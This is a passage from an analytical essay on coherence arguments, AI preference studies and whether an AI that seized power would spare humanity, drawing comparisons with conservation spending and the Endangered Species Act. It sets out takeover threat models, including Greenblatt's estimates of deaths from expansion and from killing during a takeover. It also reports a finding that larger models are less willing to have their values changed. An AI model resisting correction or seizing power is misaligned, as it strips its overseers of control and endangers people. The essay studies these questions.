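People expect more capable agents to be more consistent mainly because inconsistency can cost an agent money. The standard demonstration is the *money pump*. In one version, a landowner prefers an intact forest to a half-logged one, a half-logged one to a plantation, and a plantation to an intact forest. She starts with the intact forest. A dealer offers her a plantation for her forest plus $20, and she accepts. For another $20 he swaps the plantation for a half-logged forest, and for $20 more he swaps that for the original intact forest. She now has the same forest and $60 less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

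A natural objection is that if she knew the whole sequence in advance, she would stop partway and lose nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts this and rearranges the offers so that foresight makes her worse off. The dealer makes up to three offers, and the bargaining ends as soon as she takes one. First, she can pay $20 to keep the intact forest. If she refuses, she can swap it for the half-logged forest. If she refuses again, she can swap it for the plantation. If she refuses all three, she keeps the intact forest for free.

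She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take the plantation because she prefers it to the intact forest. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between the half-logged forest and the plantation, and she would take the half-logged forest. Refusing the first offer would leave her with the half-logged forest, and she would rather pay $20 to keep the intact one, so she knowingly pays for a forest she could have had for nothing.

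Circular preferences are only one way of failing to maximize expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit some utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms. *Completeness* requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. *Transitivity* requires that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. *Independence* requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third option. *Continuity* rules out outcomes so bad that the agent would not accept any risk of them, however small, for an ordinary improvement. Gustafsson defends the first three axioms with money pumps, but for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump.

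The exception matters for conservation because someone who would never accept the slightest risk of the gorillas' extinction in return for any profit breaks the continuity axiom, and so is not an expected utility maximizer. A dealer could get her to pay a penny to remove a 1% risk of extinction, or even a one-in-a-billion risk. She gets something she wants for the penny, so the trade is not a sure loss, though it may look foolish. Nobody has shown that she must lose by having this preference.

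### Thornley and Bales on coherence

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that theorems show that any agent that does not maximize expected utility will sometimes choose a plan that is worse by its own standards. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the theorems they cite and reported that none of them has this conclusion. Some, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, do not mention such choices. Others concern only beliefs, or assume that preferences are complete and transitive.

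Thornley mainly challenges completeness. An official might have no preference between saving a gorilla forest and building a hospital, and still have none if someone added a dollar to the hospital's budget. If she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the hospital, so Thornley calls her attitude a *preferential gap* instead. A dealer might try to exploit this gap by getting her to trade the forest for the hospital, and then the hospital for the same forest with its fence torn down. She can protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, she refuses the second trade and keeps the hospital. She never has to act against a preference, and no money pump of this type works on her.

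Bales doubts this point, because he suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to predict how an AI will behave. But he too rejects the conclusion that advanced AI will be immune to money pumps. He argues that the benefits of immunity are modest. A dealer has to know about the circle, want to exploit it and own the things to trade, and a dealer who meets those conditions can probably cheat or threaten the agent in some other way. Immunity also requires a vast amount of computation to check every preference against every other, and developers could put the same effort into making the system better at something else. Tarsney, whose model assumes expected utility maximization, is likewise sceptical that competition would eliminate every other kind of agent.

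Coherence arguments still support a pressure towards consistency, which is strongest where an agent often faces the same choices and others can profit from its mistakes. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends such a pressure against critics who thought the arguments implied none. Even full consistency would leave open what the agent wants. Bales notes that any behaviour fits some utility function. The forest owner, for example, could be described as a consistent maximizer who enjoys trading enough to pay $60 for it. We therefore have to know what an agent values to predict whether it will clear a forest.

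### Three ways to mend a circle

If capable agents do become more consistent, someone has to decide which of their conflicting preferences to give up. Bales points out that an agent with circular preferences can escape the cycle only by losing at least one of them, which is a real loss from its present point of view. The forest owner can become coherent by reversing any one of her three preferences, but only one of these changes saves the whole forest. If she comes to prefer the intact forest to the plantation, she ranks the intact forest first, the half-logged forest second and the plantation last, so she keeps the forest. If she instead reverses her preference between the half-logged forest and the plantation, the plantation ranks first. If she reverses her preference between the intact forest and the half-logged one, she logs half.

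The household with ten valleys has a similar choice. It could decide that $80 was right for each valley, offer $800 for all ten, and keep them, since clearing them would earn only $500. Or it could decide that $80 was right for the whole set, or $8 a valley, and clear them all. Greater consistency could therefore strengthen people's concern for nature or eliminate it. Choice experiments weakly suggest that people would not simply discard it, since those who see small and large benefits together do distinguish between them. But they could do this either by raising their offer for the larger benefit or by cutting their offer for the smaller one.

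People's reasons for a preference would probably affect what they choose. Someone who realizes on reflection that she wanted ducks to survive has reason to pay more when more of them are in danger, while someone who realizes she wanted to feel generous may look for a cheaper way to feel it.

### Do larger AI models have steadier preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether 23 language models had consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, swapping the order to cancel any bias toward the first option. They then checked sets of three outcomes for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets, but the largest models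 did so in less than 1%.

They also fitted a utility function to each model's answers. It gives each outcome a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and predicts that the model will choose *x* over *y* with probability

Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is ½, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. The fit improved with the size of the model. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their own top-ranked outcome more than 60% of the time.

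These models' preference for power did not increase as they became more consistent. Their preference for non-coercive power was moderate and did not change with ability. Most of the more capable models were averse to coercive power, though a few were not. This fits the landowner example, in which coherence and the desire for resources are separate properties. However, the larger models were less willing to have their values changed later, and protecting one's goals is usually listed as a convergent instrumental goal.

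Because the method requires a model to answer "A" or "B", the answers cannot show a preferential gap and may make the model's preferences look more complete than they are. A model's stated preferences may also differ from how it acts when it has land or money to allocate.

One result even points towards inconsistency. When Mazeika and colleagues offered the models $1,000 now or some other sum later, the larger models' answers fitted *hyperbolic discounting* better, as human choices tend to. They take this as a sign that the models give considerable weight to the distant future. But hyperbolic discounters also break their own plans. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment by 1 + 0.1*t*, where *t* is the delay in months. Offered $1,000 now for a stand of trees or $1,200 in three months, it sells now, because it values the later sum at $923. If both dates are a year further off, it values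 the earlier sum at $455 and the later one at $480, so it plans to wait. When the year is up, it sells immediately. Governments that promise to stop logging next year can face the same problem.

### Long tasks and scattered errors

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher now at Anthropic, doubts that greater intelligence brings consistency. He observed that humans, apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet, are "a hot mess" of conflicting and changing aims (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023). He had one group of people rank animals, AI models, famous humans and organizations by intelligence, and another group rank them by coherence. The ones that seemed more intelligent to the first group tended to seem less coherent to the second.

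*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, 2026) tested the idea on models by giving them the same problem many times, usually at least 30. It split each model's error into *bias*, which is the same on every attempt, and *variance*, which changes from one attempt to the next. Its measure is the share of total error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors scatter around the right answer scores 1.

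On science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, the share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among attempts at the same question, it was also higher in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Model size had a mixed effect. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Averaging many answers to the same question reduced the variance, but an agent can't do this with actions it can't undo, such as cutting down a forest.

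LessWrong user RobertM soon criticized the paper in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, objecting that a share of the error doesn't measure its size. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent while hardly ever going wrong. He also noted that larger Gemma 3 models made more consistent errors on four of five groups of questions. Members of the team conceded that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some of the implications. They have since renamed the measure *error-incoherence* in the paper. They defended the finding about long tasks, and argued that a powerful model with scattered errors would still be safer than one that pursued the same wrong goal every time.

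*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the finding about long tasks. On many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can lead to a wider range of answers than a short one, so the extra scatter might come from the questions, regardless of who answers them.

The two lines of research are compatible, because Mazeika and colleagues measured one-letter choices between outcomes, while Hägele and colleagues measured mistakes in carrying out tasks. A model could have quite stable preferences and still pursue them erratically. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of such systems to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. That would be a relief in some ways, but accidents can be fatal to a weaker species too. Sailors unintentionally wiped out many of the birds of remote islands by letting rats off their ships.

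## How cheap sparing is and how little concern it needs

A careless agent may wipe out a weaker species by accident, as the sailors did. An agent that chooses deliberately will weigh its concern for the species, *w*, against what it would gain by taking what the species needs. If the species is useless to the agent and nobody will punish the agent for wiping it out, the agent spares it when *w* is at least *g* − *c*, the amount it gives up by doing so. When that amount is tiny, even slight concern is enough. For this reason, some people who take the prospect of an AI takeover seriously expect many humans to survive it.

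### A millionth and a trillionth

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put figures on this idea in online debates with Nate Soares in 2023. He defined an agent's *kindness* as, roughly, the share of its resources it would use to help existing weak agents get what they want. He thought it safe to say that humans would collectively use much more than a millionth of their resources this way, though only a small part of that would go to cows. He guessed that an AI could gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. If the AI's kindness were a billionth, he saw no need for anyone to die. At a trillionth, survival might mean that the AI scanned people's brains and ran the scans later, which many people would regard as death.

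An AI would give up so little by sparing humanity because, in Christiano's view, it would mostly lose time. An AI that built up its industry as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by something like a month, which hardly matters to an agent that still has other galaxies to reach. For comparison, he calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He argued that most societies would spend far more than that on many odd aims, such as treating fictional characters well.

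Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, partly because AIs might fight one another or find it easier to win by killing us. He was arguing against Soares and Yudkowsky, who he thought gave about a 90% chance to an AI having a kindness below a trillionth. He pointed out that the one highly intelligent species we have observed has a kindness above a millionth, so it is surprising to be so confident that an AI's would be a million times smaller. How strong this inference is depends on how humans came to be kind, but we can check his figure for humans without knowing how that happened.

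### What humans spend on nature

World output in 2023 was $107.2 trillion, according to the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook*, so a millionth of it was about $107 million. *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026), from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), has the broadest estimate of spending on nature. It estimates that in 2023 governments and private sources put $220 billion into *nature-based solutions*, projects that protect, restore or sustainably manage ecosystems while also benefiting people. That is 0.2% of world output, or about 2,050 millionths.

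Much of this money is spent out of self-interest, as the definition suggests. Governments spent $190 billion of it at home, including $66 billion on farming, forestry and fishing and $42 billion on wastewater, pollution control and environmental policy. Private sources supplied $23 billion. About $7 billion of that paid for *biodiversity offsets*, with which developers make up for damage they do elsewhere. Like the law-abiding whaler, a developer may buy these because a regulator requires it. Nearly $5 billion of the private money went through supply chains for certified goods such as palm oil and coffee. Philanthropy came to less than $1 billion.

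The spending most likely to reflect real concern is the $82 billion that governments spent domestically on biodiversity and landscapes, about 770 millionths of world output. Even here the motives are mixed, because parks also bring in tourists and protect water supplies, and UNEP does not divide the money by motive. The figures are also rough, since UNEP applied the same fixed percentages to budget categories in every country. But Christiano's claim would hold even if 99% of the $82 billion was self-interested, because the remaining 1% would still be nearly eight millionths of world output.

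Spending on particular species is a stricter test, because a project for one kind of parrot is harder to explain by self-interest than a wetland restored to prevent floods. The projects that Guénard and colleagues examined received $1.93 billion from 37 governments and non-governmental organizations, the University of Hong Kong reports. They ran from 1992 to 2016, according to Down To Earth, averaging about $77 million a year. That is about 1.6 millionths of world output, which averaged roughly $50 trillion a year over that period. If tourism, publicity and other self-interested motives explain more than four-tenths of the money, the rest is less than a millionth of world output.

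| | Per year | Millionths of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Nature-based solutions, 2023 | $220 billion | 2,050 |
| Government spending at home on biodiversity and landscapes, 2023 | $82 billion | 770 |
| Sampled projects for particular species, 1992–2016 | $77 million | 1.6 |
| Finance that directly harms nature, 2023 | $7.3 trillion | 68,000 |

The figure for species is a minimum because the study covered only a sample of projects. None of these figures includes animal shelters or the enforcement of cruelty laws, which come closer to helping weak agents get what they want. Christiano is therefore probably right about the millionth, though the species projects alone would only narrowly support his claim.

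UNEP estimates that $7.3 trillion goes into activities that damage nature, 33 times the finance for nature-based solutions. This consists of $2.4 trillion in public subsidies, chiefly for fossil fuels, farming and water use, and $4.9 trillion in private loans, bonds and shares. Hardly anyone spends this money to harm animals, and a loan, unlike a ranger's salary, is not part of a year's output. The total is best read as a sign of how much people want from the land and water that animals also use, which is the *g* in the sparing condition.

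UNEP also estimates that spending on nature-based solutions would have to reach $571 billion a year by 2030, or about 0.5% of world output, to meet the world's targets for biodiversity, climate and land. So humans can be willing to give up far more than a millionth of their resources for other species and still drive them extinct, because sparing them costs thousands of millionths. An AI could be much less kind than humans and still treat us better than we treat frogs, if Christiano is right about how little it would have to give up.

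### Seventy-seven dollars from a billionaire

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development skip the question of kindness altogether and argue, much as Tipler did, that the solar system is big enough for superintelligences to leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, answered them with a calculation. He imagined a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere, and humans who ask it to leave a gap so that sunlight can still reach them. The Earth has a radius *r* of about 6.4 million metres and lies at a distance *d* of about 150 billion metres from the Sun. It therefore intercepts light over a disc of area π*r*², out of a sphere of area 4π*d*², and the gap would cost the machine

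*r*²/(4*d*²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the Sun's output, a little under half a billionth. The same fraction of $170 billion, the fortune of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, is $77. Arnault would hardly notice the loss of $77, but he will not send it to a stranger for that reason.

A machine that wanted to keep humans alive could do it with even less. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. But if *w* is zero, the machine would not give up any resources to keep them alive.

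Yudkowsky stresses that the analogy is narrow. He argues that whether Arnault spends $77 on something depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on the size of his fortune. Even if Arnault gave $77 to one cause after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion causes, and there are many more possible causes than that. Yudkowsky does not claim that Arnault never gives money away, and he agrees that Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one.

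This refutes the argument from the size of the solar system, but not Christiano's argument. Christiano and Yudkowsky roughly agree on how much an AI would give up by sparing humans, but disagree about whether it would want to spare them at all. The comparison with an arbitrary cause supports Yudkowsky only if an AI is no more likely to want human survival than to want anything else. Developers train today's models on human writing and reward them for being helpful to people, so an AI is at least more likely to care about humans than about some random arrangement of atoms. However, it could also care about humans in ways that they would hate.

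### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) used these considerations to estimate how many people would die if AIs acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. He guessed that there would be a 25% chance of human extinction and that, on average across the possible outcomes, about half of all people would die. He called his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the numbers are mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter.

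Greenblatt expects most of the danger to come from industrial expansion, in which the AIs might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. Slight concern for people could be enough to save them. He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to do this, and a 20% chance that a small motive fails to save us. The chance that a small motive is present and sufficient is then 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%. After allowing for AIs with much stronger concern, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he arrives at a 15% chance that expansion kills everyone.

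He adds about 4 percentage points for AIs that actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, and about 5 for killing during the takeover, which brings the chance of extinction to roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The average share of humanity that dies is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half. Slight concern for people does little to prevent deaths during the takeover, because an AI that is not yet secure may greatly improve its chances by killing a large part of the population.

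The 85% covers both the possibility that the AIs care about us and the possibility that somebody else, such as an alien civilization they meet later, would reward them for keeping us alive. Greenblatt also includes *acausal trade*, in which parties who never communicate each do what the other would want, because each can predict how the other reasons. Later, in the comments, he put the chance that the AIs care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on us at about 35%, and the chance that trade gives them sufficient reason, if they take acausal trade seriously, at about 75%. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one holds would be about 84%, though Greenblatt agrees that they are correlated. He had also become somewhat more pessimistic by then, putting the chance that expansion kills most people at 35%.

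In the sparing condition, a payment from aliens counts toward *u*, because it makes living humans useful to the AI. Greenblatt's optimism therefore depends more on *u* than on *w*. A reader who gives no weight to trade with aliens or distant predictors is left with Greenblatt's 35%, and should think industrial expansion would more likely than not kill nearly everyone.

### How a slight concern can fail

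Greenblatt's 20% covers several ways in which an AI could care about us a little and still let us die. One is that the AI is impatient. By waiting a month, a patient AI would lose less than a billionth of what it hopes for, but an AI that discounts the future at 5% a year, like the whaling firm, would lose about 0.4%. A slight concern for us would not outweigh that loss. Greenblatt adds that impatience makes a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI gains less from a slow plan and has more reason to accept a deal that humans offer it now.

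Competition can force even patient AIs to give up more to spare humans. Suppose two AIs start at the same size and each doubles its industry every week. If one pauses for four weeks to move people into shelters, the other becomes 16 times as large. If they later divide the reachable universe in proportion to their size, the AI that paused gets 1/17 of it instead of half. To accept that loss of about 44% of the universe, it would need to care about humans nearly as much as about everything else combined. Both could pause and lose almost nothing if each could rely on the other to do so. The whaling fleets also had difficulty relying on each other to hold back.

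An AI might also never get round to sparing humans. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities that need few resources but have little to do with their main work. A company whose directors would all gladly pay $77 to save a pond may still drain it because nobody put the pond on the agenda. He thinks this is plausible but unlikely for AIs that are managing an enormous industrial project anyway.

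A commenter suggested that an AI might care about people, but no more than about whales or chimpanzees, which fits the history of conservation uncomfortably well. Protecting all of them, with the ecosystems they depend on, would take many more resources than sheltering humans alone. Greenblatt thought it natural for an AI to care more about humans but accepted the point.

### When a billionth is a galaxy

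The most important objection in the comments is that caring slightly about something doesn't imply devoting a small share of resources to it. Even if saving the Earth took only a billionth of the reachable universe, a commenter argued, that might be an entire galaxy with a hundred billion stars, which the AI would have other uses for. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, and has no taste for variety, buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

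Let *R* be the AI's resources and *f* the fraction it gives up by sparing humans. If value is *linear* in resources, twice as much is always twice as good. The AI then compares *R*, which it gets by taking everything, with *R*(1 − *f*) + *w*, and spares humans only if

*w* ≥ *fR*.

Suppose that *f* is a billionth and that the AI values human survival as much as five extra star systems. While it expects to control a million star systems, sparing us means giving up only a thousandth of one, so it spares us. Once it expects to control a hundred billion, it would have to give up a hundred, which it values more than our survival, so it no longer spares us. Its choice changes at five billion star systems, even though its values stay the same.

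If value is *logarithmic*, each doubling of resources is worth the same as the last. The AI then compares ln(*R*) with ln(*R*(1 − *f*)) + *w*. Since ln(*R*(1 − *f*)) equals ln(*R*) + ln(1 − *f*), the resources cancel out, and it spares humans if

*w* ≥ −ln(1 − *f*) ≈ *f*.

On this scale, a *w* of one millionth is a thousand times what is needed, whether the AI owns one star or a billion galaxies.

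Greenblatt replied that he was not assuming diminishing returns. By slight caring he meant being willing to give up about a billionth of one's resources, however large they turned out to be. In the linear formula, *w* would then grow in proportion to *R*. He thinks this attitude is quite natural. Even fairly utilitarian people, he suggested, would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, because they care about what they do to those already living as well as about how matter ends up arranged.

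Humans behave more like the logarithmic agent than the linear one. They spread their money over many aims, whereas a linear agent would put all of it into whichever aim returned the most per dollar. Concern for nature also doesn't obviously shrink as people get richer. UNEP reports that government spending on biodiversity and landscapes rose by 11% in 2023, while the world economy grew by 2.8%, though a single year is weak evidence.

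But a society can behave this way even if none of its members do. If one person in a million cares only about gorillas, nobody else cares about them, and everyone earns the same, gorillas will receive a millionth of the society's income however rich it becomes. The commenter made the related point that caring in relative terms describes humans and "parliaments of subagents" well, but poorly fits a generic agent trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). In an AI made up of identical copies, no single copy would care about gorillas if the rest did not.

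An AI might also have desires of both kinds. Suppose it assigns value *a* ln(*x*) + *by* to an outcome, where *x* is the amount of resources it gives to humans and *y* is the amount it uses for something it values linearly. It will increase *x* until one more unit for humans adds only *b* in value, which happens at *x* = *a*/*b*, and will then put every further unit into *y*. Humans get a fixed amount, so their share falls towards zero as the AI's resources grow. The same happens however many logarithmic desires the AI has, as long as it also has a linear one.

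Yudkowsky expects something similar. He argues that if training leaves an AI with a hundred different desires, more energy would probably always satisfy at least one of them a little better. That would be reason enough to build a Dyson sphere, but not to refuse to leave a gap in it, because a logarithmic desire also always benefits from more energy, though by less and less. To show that the AI would refuse, he needs a desire whose returns do not diminish much, or a *w* of zero.

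An agent can count perfectly well and still place little value on a second galaxy, and logarithmic values are as coherent as linear ones. A participant in the discussion called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to share people's insensitivity to scale, because this would badly damage its other abilities. That would be true if the AI could not tell a thousand birds from a million, but not if it merely placed less value on each additional bird. Training gives models no practice in dividing up galaxies, so their behaviour on ordinary tasks is poor evidence of whether their values would turn out to be logarithmic or linear.

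### Protection "whatever the cost"

As first passed, the Endangered Species Act of 1973 seemed to put no limit on the price of sparing a species. It required federal agencies to ensure that their projects did not jeopardize a protected species' survival, and it contained no exception for expensive cases. That year a biologist found the snail darter, a fish about three inches long, in the Little Tennessee River, where the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency, was building the Tellico Dam. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped the dam, although it was almost finished. The Court held that Congress had intended to "halt and reverse the trend toward species extinction, whatever the cost".

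Taken literally, this gave every protected species an infinite *w*. Congress changed that within months through a 1978 amendment, which set up a committee of seven, most of them cabinet-level officials, that can exempt a project if five members agree. They must find, among other things, that there is no reasonable alternative to the project and that its benefits clearly outweigh those of any course that would protect the species. The committee, soon nicknamed the God Squad, applies a test similar to the sparing condition.

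In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. Its members concluded that the dam was not worth finishing, even though it was about 95% complete. They protected the fish because *g* was low, and did not have to decide how much a snail darter was worth. Later that year Congress exempted the dam in a clause attached to a spending bill, and the TVA filled the reservoir. The snail darter survived in rivers where biologists had moved some of the fish, and in other places where they later found more.

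Up to 2025 the committee had granted only two exemptions, for a dam in Wyoming in 1979 and for 13 timber sales in Oregon in 1992. This restraint may show that officials valued the species, but the procedure was also slow and politically risky, which added to *c*. Agencies could also usually protect a species by altering a project instead of cancelling it, so sparing it seldom required a large sacrifice.

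On 20 January 2025, President Trump declared an energy emergency and ordered the committee to meet at least once a quarter. On 31 March 2026 it exempted oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico, home to protected whales and sea turtles. Wyner (2026), in *Don’t let Trump and Big Oil wipe out endangered species*, reports that the meeting lasted 15 minutes and the vote was unanimous. Wyner was writing for the campaign group Earthjustice Action, which wants Congress to reverse the decision. Opponents of the drilling had already gone to court over the government fisheries agency's 2025 analysis of how it would affect protected species. In June a federal judge found that the exemption had made their case moot, as Farah (2026) reported in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*. The judge did not have to decide whether the analysis was sound, and Jones (2026), in *Gulf Energy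 Development Ruling Raises Risks*, notes that the dispute about pollution, ship traffic and habitat damage remains unresolved.

The exemption does not show that Americans had stopped caring about whales. House Democrats introduced a bill to restore the protections, and *w* may have been about the same for most voters as ten years earlier. But the officials who decided valued oil and gas highly, and the law's general commitment to species did not stop them once protection stood in the way of a whole industry. Grist's *Trump is gutting the Endangered Species Act* (2026) warns that wider changes to the Act could expose hundreds of imperiled species to greater threats from industry and development.

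Sparing humans would take less than a billionth of the resources Greenblatt's patient AI could eventually use, a far smaller sacrifice than closing the Gulf to drilling. The Gulf is more like the period around a takeover, when humans or a rival might still defeat the AI and a month's delay could deprive it of much of what it wants. An AI that would later have willingly given up a galaxy for us could kill us during that period.

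## Where concern for weaker beings comes from and whether AI would have it

An AI will give up a galaxy, or even a month, for our sake only if it cares about us at all. Humans care a little about gorillas, and gorilla reserves are a hopeful sign for us if something similar to what caused that concern is likely to act on an AI. If the cause is peculiar to creatures that began life as primate babies, the reserves are mainly evidence about primates.

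### How humans came to care about other species

Kindness between relatives is easy to explain. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out that a gene for helping others will spread if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the loss to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so the gene spreads if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. First cousins have a relatedness of 1/8, so the gain has to be more than eight times the loss. Our relatedness to a gorilla is effectively zero, so no gain to the gorilla is large enough. If our concern for gorillas comes from family feeling, that feeling has extended beyond the relatives it evolved for.

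Human concern for babies seems to extend to other species. Human babies need years of care, and in 1943 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz suggested that adults respond to babyish features, such as a round face and big eyes, wherever they see them. For *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception and gaze allocation in children* (2014), Borgi and colleagues edited photographs of people, dogs and cats to make the faces more or less babyish. Children aged three to six found the babyish versions cuter in all three species. This may help to explain why donors favour large-eyed mammals, but it hardly explains why they also give generously to marine turtles.

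Selection can also favour kindness between neighbours who are not close family. A commenter on *the curious case of pretty good human inner outer alignment*, drawing on the philosopher Brian Skyrms, points out that genes spread locally, so animals mostly interact, repeatedly, with others whose strategies resemble their own. Under those conditions, being somewhat cooperative is an advantage. The commenter doubts this helps us with a powerful AI, which will not have evolved among us and has little reason to think its choices are correlated with ours.

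Another suggestion is that people understand other minds by using their own. To guess what a frightened stranger feels, I imagine being frightened, which is unpleasant. This should work better with animals that resemble us. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, showed about 3,500 people pairs of photographs of organisms and asked which organism's feelings they could understand better, and which they would save if both were in danger. The scores were lower for organisms whose ancestors split from ours longer ago, although empathy levelled off at a minimum for very distant relatives. Apes also have more babyish young than beetles do, so the result doesn't separate empathy from family feeling. But resemblance clearly matters a lot, which is a reason to doubt that a machine would sympathize with us.

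The biologist E. O. Wilson proposed a more direct link in his 1984 book *Biophilia*. He thought humans have an inborn tendency to attend to living things because, for most of our history, people's lives depended on noticing them. *People's desire to be in nature and how they experience it are partially heritable* (Chang et al., 2022) gives this some support. It compared identical with non-identical pairs among 2,306 British twins and estimated that genes account for 46% of the variation in how strongly people feel drawn to nature. But heritability is an odd measure to use here because it concerns differences between people, so a love of nature that everyone inherited equally would have a heritability of zero. Attending to living things also doesn't require caring about them, since hunters attend closely to animals too.

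People settled New Zealand in about 1300 and hunted the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, to extinction within roughly two centuries. As far as anyone knows, these settlers had the same inborn feelings as the New Zealanders who now go to great lengths to save the kakapo, a flightless parrot. Concern for other species must therefore depend partly on something that changes faster than genes.

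Prosperity is one possible source of concern for weaker beings. People who no longer worry about food and safety may begin to see animals as companions instead of supplies or threats. Manfredo, Teel and Henry (2009), in *Linking Society and Environment*, found that mutualists, who see animals as part of their community, were more common in western American states with higher incomes, more education and more city dwellers. The recent decline of traditionalists in California fits this pattern. But someone who moves to a city also stops losing sheep to wolves. In the sparing condition, the move lowers *g*, and people can more easily profess a high *w* when other people bear the losses. Prosperity also isn't necessary for concern. The Bishnoi, a religious community in the deserts of Rajasthan, have protected antelope and trees since the fifteenth century.

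### Reasoning from one clever species

Christiano argues that if humans, the one highly intelligent species we know, are slightly kind to weaker species, then slight kindness is probably not very rare among intelligent minds. This argument does not depend on which of the causes discussed above matters most.

A single case can be strong evidence. Suppose someone is 90% sure that only one kind of mind in a thousand has slight kindness, and 10% sure that half of all kinds have it. She then learns that humans have it. With these made-up figures, her confidence in the second view should rise to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.0009), or about 98%. She should then think there is about a 49% chance that the next kind of mind she meets will have slight kindness too.

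This reasoning fails if she picked the trait because humans have it. A marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole has not shown that he can shoot. Humans make art, but if they didn't, they would have noticed some other human habit instead, and finding a habit that humans have is not evidence that other minds share it. She would have found such a trait on either view, so she should stay at 10%.

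Christiano considers this worry and rejects it in the case of kindness. Any species about to build a powerful AI, cruel or kind, would want to know whether the AI would kill it or be kind to it, so humans did not come up with the question because they liked the answer. He seems to be right about that. Soares objects to the answer. He thinks humans care about other creatures in one peculiar way out of a great many, so calling this "kindness" and then asking whether an AI will have it is still defining the target after the fact.

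An AI may also not be drawn from the same population as humans. If whatever made humans kind had only a one in ten chance of also acting on AIs, and AIs had no other route to kindness, the 49% would fall to about 5%, which is low but well above zero. In their exchange, Soares described a similar position as Christiano's: one might start at about 50%, and arguments about the peculiarities of human history might lower this to 10%, but not to 0.1%.

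Yudkowsky's list of those peculiarities is longer. In Christiano's summary, it says that our ancestors needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep exact track of favours and kinship, usually had allies living close by, used empathy to model one another, and for accidental reasons came to believe in religions and an objective morality. Christiano reports that, because so many accidents were involved, Yudkowsky thinks aliens would be kind perhaps 5% of the time and systems made by machine learning almost never.

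Christiano thinks a long list of possible causes of kindness should make us *more* confident that other minds are kind. Suppose there are ten such causes, and each independently has an even chance of acting on a given mind. Only one mind in 1,024 will have none of them, so if any one is enough for slight kindness, almost every mind will be at least slightly kind. If kindness requires all ten, only one mind in 1,024 will be kind. Christiano reads Yudkowsky's causes as separate contributions that add up, with no special combination needed. He also says nobody has explained why humans would have been unusually lucky on all of them.

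The causes on the list each seem to add to concern for weaker beings without all being required, but they are not independent. Trading favours, having allies nearby and losing track of who owes what all depend on growing up among others of about the same strength. An AI that never had equals could lack all three, so the calculation that treats the causes as ten separate coin tosses would not apply to it.

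### Niceness is unnatural

Soares had made his case a few months before that exchange, in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). He argued against the hope that an AI trained among other agents, and rewarded for treating them well, will internalize compassion much as a child does.

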